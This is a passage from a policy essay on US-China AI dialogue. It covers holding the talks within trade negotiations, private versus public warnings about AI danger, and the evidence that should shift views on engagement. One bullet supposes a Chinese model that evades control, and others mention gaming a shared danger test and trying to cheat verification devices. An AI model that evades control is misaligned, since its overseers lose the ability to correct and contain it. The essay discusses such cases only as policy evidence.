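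Holding the AI talks within trade negotiations adds to the problem. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators meet regularly, which helps if the two capitals should get used to talking before a crisis, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). But trade negotiators' job is to exchange concessions, and Sheehan's main condition for the talks is that nobody should trade safety for chips. Separate meetings between technical specialists would reduce the temptation to make that trade, with Bessent and He stepping in when the specialists need a decision.

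A private warning reaches fewer generals and company heads who could use it to ask for money, and it lets the rival's leaders change course without seeming to give in to foreign pressure. But the sender can more easily ignore its own advice afterwards, because voters and legislators haven't heard it. If the public warning in the last row came with a promise to delay a training run, it might add 14 points to restraint instead of 10, and the break-even point would fall from 58 to 42 percent. A sensible compromise is to present the evidence in private and make the promises in public.

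### What should change people's minds

A supporter of engagement should become less confident if:

- a Chinese budget or planning document cites a foreign warning as a reason for a crash programme;
- Chinese orders for advanced chips jump soon after a detailed briefing, although neither export rules nor available models have changed;
- a developer uses a shared test to train the dangerous ability that it was meant to detect;
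- Chinese negotiators discuss safety only in return for chips, or American ones only in return for trade concessions;
- a serious AI incident occurs and nobody answers the channel.

An opponent should reconsider if:

- Chinese officials receive new technical evidence of danger, and spending over the next two years stays close to its earlier trend;
- a Chinese company finds that one of its own models evades control, and Beijing shares the result;
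- the two governments use the channel during a real incident and hold back from retaliating;
- one country delays a large training run, and the other can confirm the delay and matches it;
- engineers from both countries try to cheat a verification device and fail.

The first would count mainly against the escalation objection, and the last two mainly against the infeasibility view. An opponent who relies on only one objection can ignore evidence against the other.

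Missed meetings are weaker evidence. UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but in December Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Governments postpone talks because of scandals, elections, full diaries and much else, so a delay of a few weeks should hardly change anyone's estimate. If by the end of 2027 the two governments still haven't agreed on what counts as an incident, a supporter should value the channel less and see a weaker case for engaging a rival whose awareness is in doubt.
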